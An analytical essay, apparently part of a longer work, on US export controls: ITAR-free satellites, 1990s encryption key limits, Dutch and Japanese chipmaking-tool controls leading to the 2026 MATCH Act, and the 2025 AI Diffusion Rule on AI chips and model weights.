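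The State Department suspected that Thales's "ITAR-free" satellites contained controlled parts. Thales invoked a French blocking statute when investigators asked for information, according to Export Law Blog's *U.S. Threatens Thales Alenia Space over "ITAR-Free" Satellite*, and the inquiry stayed open for more than three years. The company gave up the label in August 2013. Its statement, published by the trade newspaper SpaceNews, said that American suppliers had been classifying munitions-list parts as ordinary commercial ones since about 2000. One supplier, Aeroflex, had shipped 100 chips customised for the Spacebus 4000 to France between 2001 and 2003, and Chinese rockets had launched satellites containing them. Aeroflex agreed to an $8 million fine, SpaceNews reported. The State Department decided that the suppliers, not Thales, were responsible for any violations.

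Customers wanted satellites outside US export controls, and Thales sold them several. But the best-known European substitute relied partly on American chips, so it is better evidence of the demand for ITAR-free satellites than of Europe's ability to build one.

### Did ITAR cost American companies their market?

Critics of ITAR usually cite a fall in the American share of the satellite market. The Air Force Research Laboratory took revenue figures from an industry association and launch figures from the Federal Aviation Administration. The geostationary satellites in the last row stay above one spot on the equator.

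| US share of | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
| Geostationary ones only | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |

A 2006 essay in The Space Review, *The effects of export control on the space industry*, gives a steeper fall in the US share of commercial satellite manufacturing, from an average of 83 per cent before 1999 to 50 per cent.

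Some of this decline had nothing to do with export controls. In the late 1990s American companies built most of the satellites for large low-orbit networks such as Iridium and Globalstar, so the American share was bound to drop once those networks were complete. The American share of geostationary satellites, described in the Air Force study as a better guide to competitiveness, fell by 10 percentage points instead of 19.

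The timing also makes it hard to blame ITAR for much of the decline. The statistics count a satellite in the year of its launch, usually two or three years after the order, so customers must have ordered most of the satellites launched between 1999 and 2001 before ITAR applied again in March 1999. Yet six of the ten points lost in geostationary satellites had gone by then. Fear of the coming law may have put off a few late buyers, but it can't explain most of that early fall.

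The telecoms crash after 2000 then hit American manufacturers especially hard. Many satellite operators were also partly owned by governments that bought satellites for political reasons or wanted their own satellite industry. American rockets' share of the international commercial launch market also fell, from 40 per cent in 1996–2000 to 20 per cent in 2002–06. The Air Force study attributed this mainly to price competition and the end of the low-orbit launches.

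Hoffner adds that the American share of manufacturing revenue was returning to its earlier level by 2009 and reached 69 per cent in 2013, while satellites were still under ITAR. This counts against blaming ITAR for the whole decline, though Hoffner accepts that the share might have been higher still without it. The industry association's revenue figures also include government satellites, so Pentagon orders that European firms had little chance of winning could have raised the American share.

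Companies' estimates of lost sales are more direct, although the companies wanted looser rules. In the Air Force study, they reported losing $2.35 billion of foreign sales to ITAR between 2003 and 2006. Hoffner puts this at about 17 per cent of the industry's foreign sales but only around 1 per cent of its total revenue. BIS's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) found losses between $988 million and $2 billion for 2009 to 2012. In that survey, 257 organisations said the controls had led foreign customers to stop using American products in their designs or avoid buying them. Some respondents may have been repeating what they had heard, since 118 of the 514 that reported harm were not using the export system for space products.

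The most convincing evidence comes from individual customers. The Space Review's essay reports that in 2003 Arabsat ordered two satellites from Europe's Astrium instead of Lockheed Martin, its traditional supplier, mainly because it feared that export rules would delay delivery. Telesat Canada also chose Astrium for a satellite after tiring of ITAR paperwork. The essay also lists more than six Chinese orders lost to European and Israeli suppliers, but these are weaker evidence of unintended harm because Washington had meant to block sales to China. The documented losses of friendly customers are too few to explain most of the fall in market share.

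### The reform of 2013 and 2014

By 2012 the Departments of Defense and State wanted Congress to change the law. They argued that stricter controls than other suppliers imposed did not improve security when buyers could get similar parts elsewhere. If foreign firms stopped buying American parts, the US government would also learn less about the satellites they were building.

On 2 January 2013, President Obama signed a defence act that restored the president's power to move satellites off the munitions list. New rules in May 2014 transferred most commercial communications satellites, less capable imaging satellites and hundreds of thousands of parts to the Commerce Department's control. According to *Export Control Reform* (2014), an official summary, exporters could send many of these items to the 36 allies and partners without an individual licence, and the 25 per cent threshold applied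 again to foreign satellites going to most countries.

For China and other countries under an American arms embargo, the threshold stayed at zero. One commenter asked BIS to apply the 25 per cent rule to China too. BIS replied in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014) that the 2013 act did not allow this and that it would have refused anyway. The reform therefore removed most of the burden on trade between allies, but a European company that wanted to sell satellites to China still had to remove every controlled American part.

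### Short keys and spare keys

Encryption scrambles a message using a secret number called a key, and in the systems discussed here, the same key unscrambles it. An *n*-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A machine that tests a billion keys a second would try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes, every 56-bit key in a little over two years, and every 64-bit key in about 585 years.

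Encryption was also on the munitions list until 1996, and only products with keys of 40 bits or less qualified for easier export, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. An intelligence agency could break encryption that weak, and a foreign bank had reason to worry about using it. The Clinton administration then moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department. Under terms set out in the Federal Register (1996), companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop and market products with key recovery.

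Key recovery lets the authorities read a message without breaking the encryption. In one version, key escrow, a third party holds a spare copy of the key and gives it to the police when the law allows. Companies could export products with key recovery at any key length after a one-time review. The administration hoped key recovery would spread through a worldwide system for managing keys, so it had to persuade the allies to join. If a Swiss company could sell strong encryption with no spare key, customers who distrusted key escrow would buy from that company.

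### What the allies agreed to

Washington took its case to the OECD, which was writing guidelines on cryptography for the industrial democracies. Britain and France supported the American plan, according to Statewatch's *EU: OECD rejects US-UK-France plan*. Privacy campaigners opposed it, and a July 1996 article listed in EPIC's *OECD Cryptography Policy Guidelines* reported accusations of "policy laundering", meaning using an international body to approve a policy that is unpopular at home. A committee in Denmark concluded that the country could not regulate encryption for the moment, because a ban would be impossible to enforce and criminals would find other ways to communicate.

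Under the OECD guidelines of March 1997, national policies "may allow lawful access to plaintext, or cryptographic keys". A draft quoted in *OECD Waffles* (1997) explained that this did not mean governments should or should not pass such laws. Marc Rotenberg, a privacy campaigner who advised the OECD, said its members had explicitly rejected the American proposal. Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official in the American delegation, said the United States had probably done more to raise awareness than to win an endorsement. Both comments appear in a press report circulated by Young (1997). Baker's description fits the text better, since each government remained free to demand access to keys. But the guidelines did not include the commitments from governments that a worldwide system needed.

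Washington got further with a narrower request. In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control mass-market encryption software, which shops sell to anyone, if its keys were longer than 64 bits. This tightened the common rules, which had previously exempted mass-market software. The success was partial because the agreement did not require key recovery and the new limit was to be reviewed after two years. Taylor (1998), in *preliminary Wassenaar details from three countries*, reported that "public domain" software, which anyone may copy, remained unrestricted. Officials had not made clear whether the rules covered software sent by email or posted on a website.

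A company could need a licence to export a boxed program with 128-bit keys while a volunteer gave away equally strong code. Inspecting parcels would have done little to close this gap.

The United States soon loosened its own rules. In 1998 it dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products going to most countries. On 14 January 2000 it freed most exports of strong encryption to private customers, subject to a product review before sale and reports afterwards. It still required licences for some sales to foreign governments and armed forces, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). Wassenaar members later removed the 64-bit limit on mass-market products, and the United States did the same in June 2002.

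Foreign competition was one reason for the retreat, but American companies also wanted the export business, and the government was losing in court. In May 1999 a federal appeals court sided with Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who argued that the rules violated his right to free speech by stopping him from publishing encryption code. The government was also refusing few applications. In fiscal year 1999 it approved 1,517 encryption licences, worth about $3.7 billion, and denied 20 applications.

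### Chips that leave a trail and code that does not

In 2009 Aeroflex could still tell the State Department how many chips it had shipped to France six to eight years earlier and which satellites they were for. A satellite maker also needs more chips for its next satellite, so an American supplier's refusal to sell can hurt it years later. Published code and published AI model weights can be copied without limit, usually without a record, and nobody can recall the copies.

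*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the count and found 546 foreign products, 44 per cent of them free, according to Help Net Security's *Government-mandated crypto backdoors are pointless, says report*. These surveys are good evidence that American controls alone could not keep encryption from a determined buyer, but much weaker evidence that the controls led to the foreign products. Hoffman and colleagues also pointed to the rapid growth of the internet, which would have produced foreign encryption companies under any American policy.

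The fall from 805 to 546 is weak evidence that foreign substitutes faded once American companies could compete, because different teams carried out the surveys 17 years apart and very few products appear in both. A better test would compare strong encryption with software that American rules mostly left alone, such as programs that sign messages without hiding them. The internet would have increased demand for both. If foreign companies gained market share faster in strong encryption than in this other software before 2000, and lost that advantage afterwards, the controls would be the likely cause.

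For satellites, the test should use order dates instead of launch dates and exclude government contracts that foreigners could not win. It should also track individual parts, for instance by comparing European manufacturers' purchases of American parts that went onto the munitions list in 1999 with their purchases of similar aerospace parts that stayed under Commerce. If ITAR drove the substitution, purchases of the listed parts should have fallen more. They might not have recovered after 2014, because a company that has already paid to develop a French component has little reason to switch back. Engineering records like those behind the redesigned star tracker would therefore be especially useful, since they could show why the company changed the part.

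## Chipmaking machines: from the 2023 deal with the Netherlands and Japan to the MATCH Act

The most advanced chip factories depend on machines from a handful of companies, nearly all in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Since the first Trump administration, Washington has tried to keep the best of these machines, and many of the chips they produce, away from China. It has sometimes applied its own rules abroad and sometimes persuaded allies to write matching ones, as the Dutch and Japanese governments did in 2023. By 2026 many members of Congress thought those governments had left too many gaps in their rules. They proposed the MATCH Act, which would give allies a deadline to close the gaps. If the allies missed the deadline, the act would require the United States to control their machines itself.

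### Who makes the machines

Lithography machines print circuits by focusing patterned light onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The finest line a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

R = k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k₁ depends on the factory's process and in practice rarely falls much below 0.28. Immersion machines hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer. They use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre) with an NA of 1.35, so their finest lines are about 40 nanometres wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. With the usual NA of 0.33, the same formula gives about 11 nanometres.

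A factory can get around the 40-nanometre limit by exposing the same layer several times with slightly different patterns, though this takes longer and spoils more chips. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, used immersion machines to make a "7-nanometre" generation processor (a trade name, not a measurement) for a phone that Huawei released in August 2023. Controls on EUV machines alone therefore can't keep China from making fairly advanced chips, and most of the arguments since 2022 have been about immersion machines.

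The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines. It also makes most immersion machines, competing only with Nikon of Japan. Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, dominates the market for equipment that coats wafers before exposure and develops them afterwards, though it makes no lithography machines. It also competes with the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research in machines that deposit and etch thin films. Having so few suppliers makes lithography a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain that those in control can deny to others.

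The United States has a share of that control because ASML buys so much there. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, makes light sources for ASML's machines. Gigaphoton of Japan sells a rival laser for the deep ultraviolet models, so ASML could perhaps replace that part. Replacing every chip made in a factory that uses American tools would be much harder.

China's lithography companies were years behind when these disputes began, but they have been catching up. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet made working chips.

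The first American request to the Dutch was fairly modest. EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar Arrangement's common list, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to ship one to China. After lobbying by the first Trump administration, the Dutch government let a licence for a Chinese customer lapse in 2019, and ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

### Huawei and the October 2022 rules

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) kept making chips for it because American content made up too little of the chips' value to bring them under US rules. In May 2020 BIS rewrote the foreign direct product rule, which covers some foreign goods made with American technology, to include chips Huawei had designed. In August it extended the rule to chips other companies had designed. TSMC, which had earned about 14 per cent of its 2019 revenue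 from Huawei, stopped shipping to it in mid-September.

Unlike the French government, which had ordered Dresser France to keep working for the Soviet pipeline, Taiwan's government did not order TSMC to keep supplying Huawei. Complying also cost TSMC little, because there was a worldwide chip shortage and other customers soon bought the capacity Huawei had used. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone business. Officials in Washington saw the episode as good evidence that the rule could stop a foreign company's sales without a foreign government's cooperation.

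On 7 October 2022 BIS extended its controls from a single company to a whole industry. It required licences for American equipment going to any factory in China that made logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or finer, working memory at 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. It also barred American citizens, residents and companies from supporting such factories without a licence, even when the equipment was foreign. Within days ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

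These rules did not yet stop ASML or Tokyo Electron from selling most of their machines. American officials admitted at the time that unilateral controls would lose their effect if other countries did not join, but they acted first because talks with the allies were slow. American toolmakers lost sales as a result, and Lam Research expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion of revenue in 2023.

### The 2023 deal and what it left out

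Officials from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an agreement in Washington on 27 January 2023, but none of the governments published it. Japan then added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list from 23 July. From 1 September, the Netherlands required licences for ASML's newer immersion machines, starting with the NXT:2000i, and for some deposition equipment. Neither government named China in its rules.

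Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, gave parliament the government's own reasons for the decision: to keep Dutch technology out of foreign weapons, avoid unwelcome strategic dependencies and preserve the country's technological lead. American pressure played a part, but the government acted under Dutch law, and ASML could keep selling older machines to China.

The agreement left several gaps. One was a delay of almost eleven months between the American rules and the Dutch ones, and ASML could keep using its existing licences until the end of 2023. Its revenue from China rose from about €2.9 billion in 2022 to €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024, when it made up 36 per cent of the company's total. Some of this increase was probably stockpiling, but ASML also had a backlog of Chinese orders for machines that make older kinds of chips, and it could fill them faster when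 customers elsewhere postponed deliveries.

The controls also had a gap for older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which can make advanced chips with repeated exposures. In October 2023 BIS claimed jurisdiction over these machines if they contained any American content and were going to advanced Chinese factories. The Netherlands took over the licensing in September 2024, and the American claim ended. ASML called this a technical change and expected no effect on its finances.

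Servicing was harder to settle. American companies need a licence to maintain tools at advanced Chinese factories. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, reports that the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies do this work, even on machines those companies can no longer sell there. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at the factories to calibrate the machines and change worn parts.

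### The exemption of December 2024

On 2 December 2024 BIS claimed authority over many more foreign-made chipmaking tools. It wrote two new versions of the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment, added two dozen types of equipment to its controls and put 140 companies on the Entity List. It exempted exports from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, because they had comparable controls or BIS expected them to adopt some. Toolmakers in South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not exempt.

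Because of the exemption, a company in South Korea might need an American licence to export a machine that a Japanese company could export under a Japanese licence. This gave governments without the exemption a reason to adopt controls, and exempt governments a reason to keep theirs. But the exemption also meant that the new American rules often did not apply when the Dutch government allowed a sale that Washington would have refused. This later became one of the main complaints in Congress.

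The allies also knew that BIS could withdraw permissions it had granted. In 2023 it had given Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean memory makers, open-ended permission to bring American tools into their Chinese factories. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would revoke this permission, which it later replaced with yearly approvals.

### Nexperia and the affiliates rule

BIS's affiliates rule caused more trouble. The rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. It affected Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and appliances, because BIS had listed its Chinese owner, Wingtech, in December 2024.

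On 30 September the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to give himself a veto over Nexperia's main decisions. The next day, a court in Amsterdam suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. Karremans said he was responding to serious management failures and the danger that production and knowledge would leave Europe, and he denied acting under American pressure. But court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Zhang would almost certainly have to leave if Nexperia wanted an exemption. Both explanations may be true, since the court had its own evidence of conflicts of interest.

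China answered on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan. The company made most of its silicon in Europe but sent about 70 per cent of it to China for packaging. Carmakers began to run short of chips within weeks, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico.

Relief came from a bargain struck after Trump met Xi Jinping on 30 October: the United States agreed to suspend the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November, and China let exports from Dongguan resume. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. The company remained divided between its Dutch managers and its Chinese subsidiary, and in February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation. BIS has since extended the suspension of the affiliates rule by two months, to 10 January 2027.

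The Dutch government acted against a Chinese-owned company just as a US rule was about to apply to it, and much of China's retaliation hit European industry. Washington then traded away the rule in talks that did not include the Dutch. A Dutch minister now considering tighter controls on ASML can reasonably ask who would bear the losses from Chinese retaliation, and whether Washington would keep its own controls in place afterwards.

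### What the MATCH Act would require

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, and ten co-sponsors from both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 2 April 2026. Four senators, also from both parties, introduced a Senate bill of the same name (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 13 April.

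Under the House bill, American officials would have 60 days to list the machines and factories that matter most. They would also start asking every ally that makes such machines to adopt two kinds of control. The first would ban sales of the listed machines to anyone in China, except existing factories that foreign companies own and run, such as Samsung's in Xi'an. The second would ban sales of practically any tool or part, however ordinary, to the listed factories, and stop the ally's companies from servicing equipment already there. The bill defines servicing to include installation, repair, software updates, training and remote advice.

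The list of machines would have to include everything that already needed a licence, all immersion lithography machines regardless of precision, and several kinds of etching and deposition equipment. The factories would include those making advanced chips and any belonging to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, two Chinese memory makers or China's toolmakers.

After 150 days, officials would either certify to Congress that all allied suppliers had matched the American controls or name those that hadn't. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps. Without that certification, they would have to impose the controls themselves.

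Under the MATCH Act, US officials could restrict an ASML immersion machine bound for China in two ways. They could claim jurisdiction over the whole machine, since the bill covers any foreign product that has any American content or contains a chip that American technology probably helped to make. Or they could control only a part, for example by forbidding Cymer to supply a light source for any machine going to China. The second would raise fewer legal objections, because Cymer is an American company shipping from California, but ASML would lose the sale either way.

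An ally could get the American controls lifted by adopting its own. American officials would then monitor the ally's controls, and would have to reimpose the American ones within 60 days if they decided that the ally had materially weakened its own. A later House text specifies that weakening includes how the ally handles licence applications. American officials would therefore review individual Dutch licensing decisions even if the Dutch government did everything Washington asked.

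### How the bill changed

When the House Foreign Affairs Committee considered the bill on 22 April, Baumgartner offered a new version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, 22 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
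| Decision on licences | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Fallback without diplomacy | Automatic | Only after officials certify that diplomacy has failed | Automatic |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

The original House bill would give allies up to 240 days, counting the extension, and the substitute would give them up to 300. Under a presumption of denial, officials start from refusal but can approve exceptional cases. The substitute also dropped the automatic listing of cryogenic etching tools, which etch very deep holes at low temperature, and removed the explicit mentions of Huawei and Hua Hong. It still seems to cover nearly all immersion lithography machines, because it refers to an existing control category but omits that category's precision limit.

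A less visible change concerns foreign availability. Both original bills let officials leave most kinds of machine off the list if China already made comparable ones in quantity on the day the Act became law. A machine that Chinese companies mastered a year later would therefore stay under control. The substitute removed that date, so officials could use their annual review to drop some equipment as China caught up, although they would still have to control certain categories. Under the Senate bill, a machine could be left off only if Chinese and other adversary suppliers met 75 per cent of those countries' demand with tools that leading chipmakers elsewhere would be just as willing to use.

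The substitute also required BIS to send "is informed" letters to the heads of allied toolmakers, setting out the new controls and the penalties for breaking them. Another clause barred officials from using the extension in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over companies from allied countries. That clause protects the sponsors' constituents from being the only companies under strict rules. It is also likely to strengthen the old European suspicion, familiar from CoCom, that American security controls serve American exporters.

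The texts of the original House and Senate bills suggest that they differ in substance, although ChinaTalk describes the difference as mainly one of tone. The Senate bill would extend American control of servicing only to equipment from an ally that had failed to act, whereas the House bill would require a licence to service any foreign tool at a listed factory if even one ally refused. Japan could therefore adopt every control and still see Tokyo Electron's engineers come under American licensing because the Netherlands had refused. The House bill would also lapse after five years, so its controls would be much less permanent than ChinaTalk implies by describing them as carved in stone.

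### The sponsors' case

Supporters argue that the allies have had enough time. FDD Action, a hawkish advocacy group in Washington, endorses the bill in *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) as a way to close the gap between American and allied rules on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Congressman Michael Baumgartner made the same case when he launched the bill, in his office's announcement, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026). ChinaTalk adds that the American government had not substantively updated its chip controls since December 2024, so Congress was also trying to keep the President from bargaining them away.

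The servicing gap is the best argument for the bill. A lithography machine needs regular parts and adjustment to keep working, and ChinaTalk reports that some experts think the machines in China's advanced factories would stop working within a year if the foreign engineers left. If so, a servicing ban could reduce the output of machines China bought years ago, which a ban on new sales can't do.

ChinaTalk itself doubts that the factories would stop so quickly. Most of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's field engineers in China are Chinese, and a chip factory could hire them. Parts would be harder to replace, but Beijing RSLaser makes light sources, and unauthorised suppliers already copy many components. Chinese companies are near the frontier in etching and deposition but much further behind in lithography, where the Netherlands supplies the machines, so the bill would probably hurt China most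 there.

The sponsors also complain that American toolmakers obey stricter rules than their foreign competitors. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists this disparity among the problems the bill is meant to solve. According to ChinaTalk, servicing machines in China brings in up to 25 per cent of an allied company's income, while American firms cannot service advanced factories there.

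American toolmakers lost some customers and contracts in China, and might have grown faster without the rules, but sales to China's older factories made up for much of the lost business. Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker, earned 27 per cent of its revenue in China in its 2023 financial year and 37 per cent in 2024, compared with 26 and 36 per cent for ASML, its Dutch rival. The American controls therefore did not leave Applied Materials more dependent than ASML on markets outside China.

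### What the allies object to

The Dutch government objects mainly to the method. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma wrote in letters to parliament that countries should be responsible for their own export controls, according to a reader's comment on the ChinaTalk article. He visited Washington in June to discuss the bill, the second visit by Dutch ministers in a short time, and came away mainly irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

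The objections grew sharper in November, as the bill came closer to passing. The Dutch government formally rejected it, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It told Politico that this kind of US control over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The Dutch parliament backed the government, and The Hague Insider described the Dutch position as one of the country's strongest warnings yet (*Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and promised to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (Faisal, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, 2026).

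Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, took a similar position in early December, saying that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation and not impose them on one another. But member states, not the EU, issue export licences for these machines, so the Dutch government would decide whether to match the American controls.

The MATCH Act puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which draws on the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*. ASML expected 2026 revenue close to $45 billion, and China accounts for about a fifth of its revenue, so the estimate seems to count nearly all of its Chinese business. The actual loss could be smaller, because the April texts would let ASML keep selling its older, non-immersion machines to factories not on the list.

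ASML also argues that a ban under the MATCH Act would speed up the development of China's own machines, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying a report from the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes. ASML has an interest in saying this. China already had reason to develop its own machines after losing access to EUV machines in 2019, and it was spending heavily on lithography before the bill. But a wider ban would give Chinese toolmakers guaranteed customers in their home market.

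Japanese companies have as much reason to worry. Tokyo Electron earned about two-fifths of its revenue in China in the year to March 2025. Japan also fears retaliation. In 2024, Toyota reportedly warned officials in Tokyo that China might cut off minerals carmakers need if Japan tightened its chip controls. When senators moved to add the MATCH Act to defence legislation in July 2026, Beijing called the American measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

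ChinaTalk argues that the alliance can survive the dispute. It describes Reagan's 1982 pipeline order as sudden, whereas the bill follows years of negotiations with the Dutch and Japanese. But Reagan had also spent months trying to persuade the Europeans. ChinaTalk's stronger argument is that the Netherlands and Japan already accept much of the aim. They have controlled exports of advanced chipmaking machines since 2023, whereas the Europeans wanted the pipeline. The remaining disagreements, over older machines, maintenance and who decides, might be easier to settle if the deadline did not make any Dutch concession look like obedience.

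### The bill in early December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report that Senator Jim Banks' office reposted, said that leading senators would add the act to the annual defence bill, along with two bills on AI chips. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so a measure included in it has a much better chance of becoming law than a separate bill. The Trump administration had not publicly stated a view. American Compass, a conservative think tank, and two allied groups urged House leaders to keep the three measures, and described the Senate's version of the MATCH Act as stronger than the House committee's.

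On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the three bills the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). But on the morning of 8 December, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, had said the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. Gallego still expected enough support in Congress to keep restricting exports of advanced chip technology to China, and a scandal over the possible smuggling of Nvidia chips had made members keener to act.

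Later that day, House Republicans published the text of the defence bill, which included the MATCH Act. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a National Security Council official under Biden, as saying that negotiators had softened the act but that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that companies can currently sell to China.

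The House could vote that week, and Congress aimed to finish the bill before the end of the year. It would then need Trump's signature. Sjoerdsma had interrupted a trade mission in the United Arab Emirates to lobby against the measure in Washington, where his meetings were due to start on 9 December, the day after the text came out. The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026) called the trip a last-minute effort.

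## The AI Diffusion Rule and the sale of AI chips to allies

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, including 17 of the EU's 27 members. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply with it. It then negotiated large chip sales to Gulf states one by one and approved some sales to China. It also drafted a worldwide rule that would have treated close allies more strictly than Biden's rule did, but withdrew it. In November 2026 it adopted narrower controls on five countries and on data centres that serve Chinese companies.

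Allies, which are sellers in the disputes over chipmaking machines, are mostly buyers of AI chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Washington can therefore cut an ally's supply without the ally's cooperation, though it still needs help to stop buyers from reselling the chips.

### Three groups of countries

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world and set different terms for three groups of countries. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

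Buyers in 18 allied countries could buy as many chips as they wanted without a licence, provided they had their headquarters in one of those countries or the United States. The 18 were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS would normally refuse licences for China, Russia and the other countries under an American arms embargo. Buyers in the remaining countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, could buy chips up to a national cap.

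A data-centre operator could avoid the cap by winning BIS's approval. Companies from the United States or the 18 allies could apply for "universal" status, which let them build in most of the world after a single approval. They could put no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one capped country and no more than a quarter in all capped countries combined. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Companies from capped countries could apply for "national" status, one country at a time. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), national status allowed them up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years.

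BIS did not count approved operators' chips towards the national caps. Microsoft could therefore have built a data centre in Poland far larger than the Polish cap allowed, while a Polish company without approval would have had to compete for chips under the cap. Very small buyers were exempt, because orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year needed no licence.

### One country's cap in chips

BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP). To find it, multiply the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip when BIS wrote the rule, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the national cap as 790 million. Dividing one by the other gives

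790,000,000 / 15,800 = 50,000 chips.

The cap covered a country's purchases until the end of 2027, and a government could double it by signing an agreement with Washington. Without an agreement, a country could buy about half as much computing power over three years as Elon Musk's company xAI had installed in a single data centre in Memphis by late 2024, before the rule existed. xAI had put 100,000 H100s there, and it doubled that number within months. Because the cap was based on performance, it also allowed fewer chips as they improved. Nvidia's next main model, the B200, scores about 36,000 on the rule's performance measure, so the cap would have covered only about 22,000 of them.

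Still, a country that put its entire allowance of 50,000 H100s in one building could have trained a model near the frontier in 2025, though it would soon have fallen behind. In training, each H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 50,000 of them perform 2 × 10¹⁹. At that rate, they would take about 58 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, a very large training run by the standards of early 2025.

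Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that BIS deliberately set the allowances for approved national operators one generation behind what it thought the most advanced models would need.

### The control on model weights

The rule also created the first American export control on model weights. It covered closed models (those whose weights have not been published) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies from the 18 allies could generally receive the weights without a licence. BIS would presume against granting a licence for most other destinations.

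A national cap on chips would achieve little if a company could train a model in Texas and copy the weights to a server anywhere, so BIS also controlled the export of some model weights. It exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best published one. Requiring a license to export those closed models would have made little sense when anyone could download a better one.

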